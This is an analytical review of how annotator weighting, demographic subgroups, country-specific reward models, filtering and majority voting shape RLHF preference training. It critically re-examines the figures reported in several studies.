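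The test results don't settle how much an annotator's country matters. Everyone in US-Rep was American, yet it lost to the Hard Panel on rules that Americans had written. Perhaps nationality makes little difference to clauses about friendliness and impartiality, or perhaps the Hard Panel's other advantages outweighed its effect. Those include more repetition, quotas on more attributes and equal weight for every annotator, which US-Rep's training did not have.

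A different draw could also have had a different mix of countries. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that algorithms like LEXIMIN produce lotteries that contain only a few distinct panels. Many lotteries give the same set of inclusion probabilities, and software details determine which one an organizer gets. To test the effect on attributes without quotas, de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category, such as age, from the quotas of real assemblies. For a fair fraction of the groups in that category, no panel in the lottery had an appropriate number of people from the group.

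Soft Panel is less exposed to this problem because it depends only on each person's inclusion probability, not on who ends up on a panel together. As a remedy for Hard Panel, De Azevedo and Gölz propose drawing with equal probability from all the panels that satisfy the quotas. Their algorithm could do this for 78 of 86 real assemblies. A team could use it to draw a varied set of panels, train on each, and see how much the results depend on the draw.

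### The revised version for ICML

Sana and colleagues later revised the work for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 and retitled it *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. The preprint had suggested other ways to turn inclusion probabilities into weights but tested none of them. The revised version tests several, along with other panel sizes and a second preference dataset.

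The conclusion is more cautious than the preprint's, with the abstract describing sortition-based correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but Soft Panel is more competitive when restricting training to one panel throws away much higher-quality data. The abstract gives no figures for this and doesn't mention repeated seeds or repeated panel draws.

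The dependence on data quality fits the doubts about the original result. If the comparison between the two methods changes with the quality of the discarded pairs, then Hard Panel's score depends on both the quality of its annotators' pairs and how well those annotators represent the population. On PRISM, the lottery may have kept pairs that were at least as useful as the ones it dropped. A developer using the same quotas on another dataset could find that the panel does worse than weighting everyone.

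## What happens when a model learns from one group or country alone?

Training a model only on feedback from liberals gives liberals all the weight. Comparing that model with one trained only on feedback from conservatives gives a rough upper limit on how much reweighting the two groups could change a model's preferences. For a single pair of responses, the limit is exact, because weighted support always lies between the two groups' levels of support. Trained language models can exceed the limit, but a model trained on a mixture of feedback should usually fall between the two single-group models.

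### Training on one demographic group

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 annotators through Prolific, 563 of them in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each annotator rated five responses for five qualities on a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", which gave 5,475 ratings for each quality. The training experiments used two of the qualities, toxicity and emotional awareness (how well a response recognizes and considers the user's emotions).

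All the prompts touched on gender. The responses came from an older 7-billion-parameter model without safety filters, and the researchers varied them by telling it to answer, for example, as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Annotators therefore saw far more offensive answers than a commercial chatbot would normally give. The German annotators read translations.

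Ali and colleagues then compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black annotators. For each comparison, they used DPO to train one model on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings from both groups. They repeated this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini gave each response a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and a score of either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. The table shows the average difference across the seven models.

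| Comparison | Quality used in training | Difference in that quality | Difference in the other quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 (p = 0.010) | Not significant (p = 0.500) |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 (p = 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.880) |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 (p = 0.002) | Not significant (p = 0.860) |

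A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini classified about five more responses in every hundred as emotionally aware when liberals had done the rating than when conservatives had. This is the effect of moving all the weight from one group to the other. If the effect is proportional to weight, moving 20 percentage points of weight from conservatives to liberals would change about one response in a hundred.

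Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.243 compared with the untrained models. The toxicity gap between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's is about a seventh of that reduction. Training on everyone's ratings raised the emotional awareness score by only 0.083, and the gap between the liberal and conservative models is more than half of that increase. These comparisons are rough because the full dataset was larger than any single group's.

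The lack of an effect on toxicity helps rule out the explanation that liberals simply gave more careful ratings. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings also cut toxicity, by about 0.15. If the liberal model had just learned the same behavior better, it should also have been less toxic, by roughly 0.09 if the two effects are proportional. A difference that large would probably have been significant, since a difference of 0.035 was significant in the comparison of women and men. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, the two models in a pair typically scored a little over one percentage point apart. Averaged over the seven language models, no group led by more than 0.8 points.

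The same reasoning doesn't work for women and men. A toxicity gap of 0.035 would correspond to a proportional difference of about 0.01 in emotional awareness, which this experiment was too small to detect.

### Why a shared pool of responses helps

PRISM's annotators wrote their own prompts, so training on one country's annotators also changes the mix of topics. Ali and colleagues avoided this by drawing every annotator's five responses at random from the same pool of 1,761. A difference between two of their models therefore can't come from one group asking more often about abortion.

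The groups did not rate the same responses, though. The dataset's 138 Black annotators supplied about 690 ratings for each quality, so they covered at most 39% of the pool. The same number of ratings from White annotators would cover a different part of it. These differences are random and don't favor either group in the long run, but they don't average out in a single experiment.

The seven language models are weaker evidence than seven separate experiments because they all learned from the same ratings. Their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on one model or one training run, but it can't show that another 138 Black annotators would have produced it. Ali and colleagues also equalized the number of ratings from White and Black annotators but don't describe matching the groups on other traits, so the groups may also differ in age, politics or country.

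### Different values, or a different use of the scale?

Black annotators had 44% greater odds than White annotators of giving a response a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% greater odds than liberals. If half of White annotators agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 59% of Black annotators would agree. Yet the models trained on Black and conservative annotators' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness.

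DPO uses only the order of the ratings, and adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change that order. So Black and conservative annotators must also have put the responses in a different order, or ordered them less consistently.

A different order could reflect different values. For example, Black annotators may recognize emotional awareness in a style of answer where White annotators and GPT-4o-mini miss it. Less consistency could come from how people use the scale, because a group that gives most responses one of the top two ratings produces many ties, which leaves fewer useful pairs.

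The method of pairing ratings probably made this worse. Each annotator rated five responses out of 1,761, so few people can have rated two answers to the same prompt, and most pairs must compare ratings from different people. In PRISM the same person scores both responses, so any leniency cancels out, but here a lenient annotator's 4 can beat a strict annotator's 3 even if the second response was better. A group whose members vary a lot in leniency would give noisier pairs.

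Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group, but only for toxicity ratings. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.44 for Black annotators and 0.35 for White annotators, so Black annotators' ratings do not seem to have been noisier. It was slightly lower for conservatives (0.33) than for liberals (0.39). Noise is therefore a more plausible explanation for the political gap than for the ethnic one.

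GPT-4o-mini's scores can't settle the question because they measure how closely a model's answers match GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness. A model that had perfectly learned Black annotators' standard could still score lower. Two human experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's judgments and agreed with it 85% of the time. Random errors would only shrink the measured gap, but a bias toward one style, such as a therapist's tone, could create a gap by itself.

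A better test would have Black and White annotators rate both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, the difference between the models would reflect different values. If both groups preferred the same model, one set of ratings probably just trained a better model. Ali and colleagues did not run this test, so their finding that White and liberal feedback produces more emotionally aware models holds only by GPT-4o-mini's standard.

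### One reward model per country

Country made less difference than gender, politics or ethnicity in these ratings. After accounting for the other traits, Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between Germans and Americans on any of the five qualities. But both countries are rich and Western, and PRISM allows a wider comparison.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained separate reward models for seven countries in PRISM. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they treated as the majority view. They started with two existing reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. For each country, they trained a copy of both models further on that country's preference pairs. They held back 15% of each country's annotators to test how well the models predict the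 choices of people who were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

| Country | OpenAssistant, before | After country training | Tülu 3, before | After country training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
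| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

Training on people from a single country improved the small model by 3.6 points on average and Tülu 3 by 0.3. Both became worse at predicting South Africans' preferences. Tülu 3 without this training did slightly better than the small model with it, so switching to a stronger general reward model helped about as much as learning from people in the annotators' own country. If national tastes were a large part of what people in PRISM wanted, Tülu 3 should have gained more.

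The results for single countries are uncertain. Mexico's accuracies across different training settings all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 122, so its test set probably had 122 pairs. Its 9-point gain would then be about 11 pairs. At PRISM's average of about 41 pairs per annotator, the test set would come from perhaps three or four people. Repeating the training with other seeds does not show how the result would change with other annotators from Mexico.

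Oh and colleagues' own contribution is a way to weight pairs within a country. They score each pair with the starting model's reward $\hat r$ and give it the weight

$$W = \min\left(e^{(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-))/T},\ 1\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $T$ controls how sharply the weight falls. A pair keeps its full weight if the starting model agrees with the annotator. With $T = 1$, the weight drops to 0.37 if the starting model scores the preferred response one point lower than the other, and to 0.05 if it scores it three points lower. They combine this with a filter that removes the pairs on which the starting model already agrees with the annotator. The idea is to learn from mild disagreements, which may reflect culture, and mostly ignore extreme ones, which may be mistakes.

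With default settings, this raised the small model's average from 62.1% to 62.7%. Tuning raised it to 63.4%, but Oh and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have chosen the settings that scored best on the test pairs. On Tülu 3, the best version reached 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for plain country training. The largest gain over plain training was 6.7 points in Mexico, or about eight pairs.

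The weights also reduce a country's influence, as intended. On pairs the small starting model had got wrong, plain country training got 27% right, while the weights alone got only 18%. Filtering without weights increased the country's influence, getting 63% of those pairs right but only 47% of all pairs, which is worse than guessing. A developer could make a reward model look very Chilean by training it only on cases where Chileans disagree with everyone else, but it would then predict most Chileans' preferences badly.

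Many of the disagreements probably have little to do with culture. One of the most extreme examples that Oh and colleagues list involves an answer about slicing a cheesecake that breaks off into program code. Their filter did better than randomly removing the same number of pairs, at 63.7% against 60.3%, and they take this as a sign that it finds culturally distinctive preferences. But a model usually learns more from examples it gets wrong or is unsure about, whatever the reason, so the same result could appear with annotators from a single country.

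### How often does a country's model change its choice?

Accuracy figures from Oh and colleagues imply how often each country's model prefers a different response from the starting model. For the small reward model trained on Mexican annotators, it was 24% of test pairs. The starting model got 48.4% of the pairs wrong, and training corrected 34.5% of those mistakes, or 16.7% of all pairs. Accuracy rose by only 9.3 points, so training must also have introduced new mistakes on 7.4% of all pairs. Oh and colleagues don't report how often two countries' models prefer different responses from each other.

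In the other countries, the share of preferences that flipped ranges from 14% for Israel to 21% for South Africa, and the average is 19%. On average, training corrected the model's preference on about 11% of pairs and made it wrong on about 8%, so accuracy barely moved. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore miss most of the change.

This 19% doesn't isolate the effect of nationality, because any training on PRISM would have changed some of the starting model's choices. That model had learned from other data, and PRISM's answers are short and come from 21 particular models. The 19% also doesn't measure how far apart the countries are. If two countries' models each flip 19% of the starting model's choices, they could agree on every pair, by flipping the same ones, or disagree on as many as 38%.

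Two useful controls would be to train a model on the same number of pairs from a random mixture of countries and to test each country's model on every other country's annotators. If the Chilean model predicted Canadian annotators' preferences as well as the Canadian model did, the country labels would have added nothing.

### Matching a country's survey answers

The larger gains came on GlobalOpinionQA, Anthropic's collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. Oh and colleagues had each reward model score the possible answers to a question, then measured how closely the scores matched the percentages of people in a given country who chose each answer. On this measure, 100 is a perfect match.

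| Country | Starting model | Oh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 83.0 | 92.6 |
| Mexico | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| Canada | 82.9 | 91.9 |
| Australia | 82.1 | 81.8 |

These four are a selected group. An earlier anonymous draft of the study, *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, explains that GlobalOpinionQA had no data for South Africa and that the researchers left out New Zealand and Israel because plain country training had beaten their method there. The results also lack a score for plain country training, so they can't show whether the gain came from the new weights or simply from training on PRISM.

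Smaller gaps between reward scores could explain much of the improvement. Suppose 60% of a country answers yes to a question and 40% no. If a reward model scores yes three points higher, the softmax function turns this into 95% yes and 5% no. If further training shrank the gap to 0.3 points, the result would be 57% yes and 43% no. The similarity score would rise from about 62 to about 98, although the model would still prefer the same answer and would have learned nothing about the country. Oh and colleagues don't specify how they turned scores into percentages, but any method that depends on the size of the gaps has this problem. The gains of about 9 points in Chile, Mexico and Canada are also suspiciously similar for models that are supposed to have learned three different cultures.

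Even if a reward model's gain on survey questions is real, a chatbot trained with it might not improve. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tested whether language models adopt a reward model's preferences, using 554 opinion questions about countries from Reddit, such as which one has the best flag. The reward model had its own ranking of countries, but language models trained with it largely kept the preferences they already had, because questions like these did not come up in preference training. Oh and colleagues do not report training a language model with their rewards, so the effect of a Chilean reward model on a chatbot remains unknown.

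### Giving more weight to one person

PRISM-X comes closest to giving a single annotator all the weight, but its personalized model still learned from everyone's pairs, and only a short learned code was specific to each person. A model trained on one annotator alone would probably have too few pairs to learn from.

The 530 returning annotators each talked with four models side by side: the personalized, pooled and untuned versions of Llama, and an untuned version given a written description of the annotator. The conversations covered the three types in the original study and a new one, emotional wellbeing. Annotators first picked the best opening response, then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each on a 100-point scale.

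| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | baseline |
| Untuned with a description of the annotator | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled training produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalization added the remaining 1.46 points, a statistically significant gain, but the two models' rankings after the conversations did not differ significantly. For the opening response, the gap corresponds to people choosing the personalized model over the pooled one about 53% of the time, and it just missed significance after correction for the number of tests.

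Shared tastes explain some of this. Both trained models wrote longer opening responses than the untuned one, about 355 characters against 306, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being picked by 1.57. The trained models were also more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and annotators rewarded both traits. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost more of its advantage than the personalized one. Much of what the pooled model learned was therefore a preference that most annotators share, and reweighting them would change it little.

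Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason for the small margin. Because people wrote their own prompts, a pooled model can learn to answer each kind of question the way the people who ask it prefer. If the returning annotators raised the same topics as they had two years earlier, the pooled model was already partly personalized. The link between topics and identity that makes reweighting on PRISM hard to interpret may therefore have helped the pooled model satisfy individuals.

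### Can simulated users replace the annotators?

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each annotator, based on that person's demographic details and their own description of their values and how they wanted a model to behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations and then ranked the models.

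Both versions came close to the average human result, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between simulated and human estimates of how strong the four models were. They did much worse at predicting what a particular person preferred:

| Who ranked the models | Picked the same favorite as the annotator |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the annotator's conversations | 40.1% |
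| The annotator's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row compares each person's ratings with the ranking they gave in the same session. The two disagreed about the person's favorite nearly a third of the time, which limits how precisely any model could fit one annotator.

The simulation given the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, the reverse of the human result. Simulated users could detect the large difference between trained and untuned models, but could not reliably detect the small one between two ways of using the same feedback. Most changes to annotator weights should also produce small differences.

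Part of the problem was a bias toward whichever model came first. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position 7.2% of the time. People ranked each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Random ordering keeps this bias from favoring a particular model, but the bias still adds a lot of noise to each judgment.

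Real annotators brought up abortion, immigration to the UK and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, while the users simulated by GPT-4o tended to discuss standard debate topics such as remote work or universal basic income. The simulated users also differed much less from one another. If groups disagree most on the contentious subjects that GPT-4o avoids, testing annotator weights with simulated users would probably underestimate the weights' effect.

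## What happens when inconsistent or outvoted annotators are discounted?

A developer who would never decide to count one political group half as much as another may still filter out annotators whose ratings look careless, or keep only the majority's answer when annotators disagree. Both steps set annotator weights, even though they look like routine data cleaning. Filtering out an annotator gives that person a weight of zero on every item, while majority voting does so only on the items where they were outvoted.

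Suppose three annotators judge each preference pair and the developer keeps only the majority label. On a 2–1 pair, the losing vote then counts for nothing and each winning vote supplies half of the label, rather than the third it supplies on a unanimous pair. For a single pair, this can't change which response is preferred, because the majority label and the average vote favor the same side, so it only makes the reward model more certain. With all three votes, the loss on a 2–1 pair is lowest at a reward difference of about 0.7, whereas with the majority label alone it keeps falling as the difference grows.

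Discarding outvoted annotators' votes can change which response a reward model prefers when the model generalizes from one prompt to another. Suppose three annotators compare a short and a long answer to each of ten prompts. The short answer wins 2–1 on six prompts, and the long answer wins 3–0 on the other four. Short answers get 12 of the 30 votes but six of the ten majority labels. A reward model that could learn only one general preference about length would favor long answers if trained on every vote and short answers if trained on the majority labels.

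Majority voting is impossible on PRISM because only one person judged each prompt. Researchers can filter annotators on any dataset, and they usually start before training. Ali and colleagues removed about 25% of the people they recruited, for reasons such as failing attention checks or finishing in under five minutes. That left 1,095, so roughly 365 people had no influence on any of the models.

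### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used to train language models do not reflect a real preference. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. To find out how much such annotators matter, Ghafouri and colleagues used harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 annotators each rated the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

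Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept a label only if all three models agreed on it. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$, as long as the annotator had rated at least five prompts in the theme:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of } a\text{'s ratings in random groups of the same size}}$$

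A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as among unrelated prompts. Most annotators' average ratio was below 1. The averages were spread over a gradual range, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label of 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

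Both headline numbers probably overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, though the abstract presents them as the shift that filtering causes. The average of all annotators lies midway between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points. For the labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The headline 18.7% seems to add these two counts, which total 28 of 150 prompts. Filtering out the less consistent half would change only 17 labels, or 11.3%.

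Li and colleagues also chose borderline prompts. About 64% come from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift is most likely to change a majority. A more ordinary set of prompts would have fewer flips. Some flips could be due to chance, and splitting the annotators into random halves would show how many.

The ratio may favor strict annotators. Suppose a theme contains three prompts with true severities of 60, 80 and 100, and three prompts outside the theme have severities of 0, 20 and 40. One annotator rates every prompt 30 points too high and another rates every prompt 30 points too low, as far as the scale allows. Within the theme, the strict annotator gives 90, 100 and 100, and the lenient one gives 30, 50 and 70. Both apply a fixed standard, but the strict annotator's ratio is 0.04 and the lenient one's is 0.48, because the strict ratings bunch at the top of the scale.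 The effect would reverse for a mild theme, but all of these themes are kinds of harm. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from the formula.

Demographic traits did not predict inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio for 97 annotators from gender, age, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures. The largest demographic difference was 0.044, for women, compared with a typical ratio of around 0.87, and it was not significant at the 5% level. The sample is too small to rule out small effects, but filtering on this ratio would probably not remove any one demographic group.

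The filter still wasn't neutral, because it mostly removed people who considered the prompts less harmful. A developer who compared the annotators' ages and ethnicities before and after filtering would see little change. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings, but the traits they tested explained only 2.3% of the variance.

The annotators in this study rated prompts rather than responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings. The study therefore shows that labels flipped, but not that a trained model's preferences would. They suggest multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score, which gives the weighted loss from earlier with reliability as the weight $w_i$, but leave open whether this would improve a reward model.

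### Five ways to handle disagreement

In their study comparing women's feedback with men's and liberals' with conservatives', Ali and colleagues also prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version. On average, about three people rated each response, and they disagreed in roughly 85% of cases. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

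| Rule | What goes into training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One annotator | One person's rating of each response | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only responses that everyone rated the same | −0.039 |

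In this study, how disagreement was handled affected toxicity more than whether the ratings came from women or men. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did. The gap between models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings was 0.035, less than half as large, even though that comparison moved all the weight from one group to the other. The political and ethnic gaps concern emotional awareness, so they are not directly comparable.

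The number of points on the rating scale also affected how much toxicity fell. The reduction was 0.242 with the original five-point ratings, 0.225 when Ali and colleagues converted them to a three-point scale, and 0.198 with a two-point scale that dropped "Neutral". The two-point scale also filters annotators, since anyone who answered "Neutral" has no weight on that response. The three-point scale keeps everyone but merges "Agree" with "Strongly Agree", which turns some clear preferences into ties. The difference between the five-point and two-point reductions is 0.044, slightly larger than the gender gap.

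### Different weights or less data?

Discarding ratings changes the annotators' weights and also leaves less training data. The loss is clearest when full consensus is required. If about 85% of responses had some disagreement, only around 260 of the 1,761 remained. A model trained on so few would probably have improved little whichever ones they were, so the result of −0.039 is almost no evidence about the value of dissent. A fair control would be a model trained on 260 responses picked at random.

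The middle three rules are more informative because each leaves only one rating per response. Averaging still did much better than majority voting, by 0.071. Keeping all 5,475 ratings, three times as many, added only another 0.013. The number of ratings therefore probably explains little of the gap between keeping everything and majority voting. Averaging may have worked better because it lets every annotator affect the result.

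Majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating, which random tie-breaking would explain. With three annotators and five possible ratings, all three often differ, and the "majority" is then one of their ratings picked at random. The same happens whenever two annotators disagree and there is no third. Majority voting might do better with ten annotators per response or only two possible ratings.

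Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Their results show that it wastes information, but they did not test whether the outvoted annotators came from particular groups. Training on nearly every version of the data also lowered toxicity, to different degrees. The models trained on majority votes may have learned the same preferences less thoroughly, whereas training on women's or men's ratings could change which preferences a model learns.

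### What reward models learn from majority labels

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how majority labels affect a reward model. They used MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. After excluding pairs on which people had only slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

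Llama-3-8B reward models were trained on either the majority labels or every annotator's label, then tested on 500 new pairs. The table shows the average probability that the MultiPref models gave to their preferred response.

| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Annotators disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% |

The reward model trained on majority labels was as confident about pairs that divided people as about pairs they agreed on. Training on all the labels lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pair by about the same amount. The majority-label model predicted 66.3% of individual choices correctly, slightly more than the all-label model's 64.8%.

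Outvoted annotators therefore seem to affect the size of the reward differences more than the choice of preferred response. Over all 500 pairs, average confidence fell from 76.2% to 64.7%, which corresponds to the reward difference shrinking from about 1.2 to 0.6. Larger reward differences in policy training make a language model favor one answer more strongly, so training on majority labels would have this effect, including on questions that divide people.

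Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained reward models that predict a spread as well as an average for each response. These models were about as accurate as an ordinary model trained on majority labels, and they could tell divisive pairs from pairs that annotators agreed on better than chance. Given one pair of each kind from MultiPref, they would identify the divisive one about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model.

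Later work has built on this idea. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train on the share of annotators who chose each response, known as a soft label. Because a Bradley-Terry model can't tell a divisive pair from two nearly equal responses, their model gives response $y$ both an average reward $r(y)$ and a spread $s(y)$:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \Phi\left(\frac{r(y) - r(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(y')^2}}\right)$$

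where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. If $y$ leads by 1 point and both spreads are 2, annotators choose it 64% of the time. They would also choose it 64% of the time if the lead were 0.25 and both spreads 0.5, so preferences alone can't separate strong disagreement from mild indifference. Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels for each response, saying whether it clears a low and a high bar for quality. This improved results on four datasets. The extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, however, so whoever shaped those models also gets a say.

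Keeping outvoted annotators does not necessarily narrow the gap between groups. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested classifiers that rate the severity of cyberbullying. A model that outputs the full distribution of labels matched both men's and women's judgments better than a model trained on majority labels, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same.

### Mistake or disagreement?

The case for discounting some annotators is that people misclick, misread or rush, and pooled training gives their mistakes the same weight as careful judgments. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces the usual remedy to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates each item's true label and each annotator's error rate together. Annotators who often disagree with the estimated labels get less influence.

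Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the same logic to preference pairs. If the language model currently gives probability $p$ to the response an annotator chose, and the annotator's estimated reliability is $\eta$, the chance that the choice was correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 picks a response to which the model gives 70%, RE-PO assigns a $w$ of 0.90. If the model gives that response only 10%, $w$ falls to 0.31, and RE-PO trains with a weight of 0.31 on the annotator's choice and 0.69 on the opposite one. This is harsher than ignoring the vote, because the vote now counts mostly for the other side. RE-PO also resets each annotator's reliability to the average of their $w$ values, so annotators who often disagree with the model have less influence on later pairs.

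Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and three similar training methods. It generally raised the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday instructions, by up to 7.0 percentage points, and they also reported clear gains on MultiPref. This is good evidence that some discounting improves a model by a general standard of quality. But RE-PO assumes that every pair has one correct answer, so it can't distinguish a person with unusual but consistent taste from a careless one, and win rates don't measure what people with unusual tastes lose when their judgments are discounted.

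Whether to discount outvoted annotators depends on how much of the disagreement is error, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues also studied. In the MultiPref disagreements they examined, errors in the responses contributed to 14% and different tastes in length to 38%. Across both datasets, they attribute more than 75% of disagreements to factors such as taste or vague prompts. These shares come from only 50 pairs per dataset, which three of the researchers labeled with moderate agreement. Even so, errors would have to be several times as common as they found before it was safe to assume that an outvoted annotator was wrong.

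In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) present a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to discard labels that look like noise while keeping disagreements between groups. Models trained on the resulting labels did significantly better than models trained on labels combined in traditional ways. But the approach depends on the groups the developer supplies. If differences are mostly individual, as Raj found for how PRISM annotators use the rating scale, the model may still treat a lone dissenter's labels as noise.

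Evidence that outvoted answers are valid can also be misleading. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. But the participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence than the 79% figure that the discarded answers made sense.

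A more direct way to tell noise from dissent is to ask annotators the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats don't flag someone who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way, which is an advantage when deciding whom to filter out, because that person disagrees with other annotators but not with themselves.

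## How large are the shifts next to training noise?

No study appears to have trained models on PRISM with several seeds under each of two annotator weightings and compared the flip rates. Most experiments on annotator weights trained one model per condition, so they can't show how much a rerun alone would have shifted the results. But two PRISM studies repeated some of their training, and a third study, which used opinion polls, repeated its training at eleven mixtures of two groups' answers.

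### Four sources of noise

A new training seed gives a slightly different model, and averaging over several seeds shrinks this noise.

Running more seeds doesn't account for which annotators were recruited, because every seed learns from the same people. Another 1,500 recruits would have judged differently, and the same recruits might have judged differently on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one annotator gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to the same response to the same prompt. They searched only for gaps of at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how common such inconsistencies are.

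*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) is evidence that seeds and samples need separate treatment. The study trained classifiers on different samples of data and counted the predictions that changed, which it calls "churn" (another name for the flip rate). Averaging models trained on resampled data reduced churn on all three data splits tested, but averaging models that differed only by seed did not do so consistently.

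The choice of test questions also adds noise. A flip rate of 15% measured on 1,000 response pairs has a standard error of about 1.1 points. In the same churn experiments, a new data split changed one method's flip rate by as much as 5.6 points. The difference between two methods changed by at most 3.9 points, because both were tested on the same examples. Researchers comparing annotator weights should likewise test every model on the same pairs.

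If a person or a language model compares the answers, the judge adds a fourth kind of noise. Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rank the answers to each question five times in shuffled order, and an answer came first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its position in the list. Shuffling keeps this position effect from favoring any one model. But five rankings of the same answers carry less information than rankings of answers to five new questions. Treating all 15,000 rankings as independent would give a margin of about ±0.8 points around Soft Panel's 52.0% win rate, while resampling whole questions gives ±1.4. Neither margin accounts for a consistent bias in GPT-5.2's rankings, such as a preference for one style.

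### Subtracting the flips that a rerun causes

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much two models differ. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), two classifiers that are right 90% and 91% of the time could disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%.

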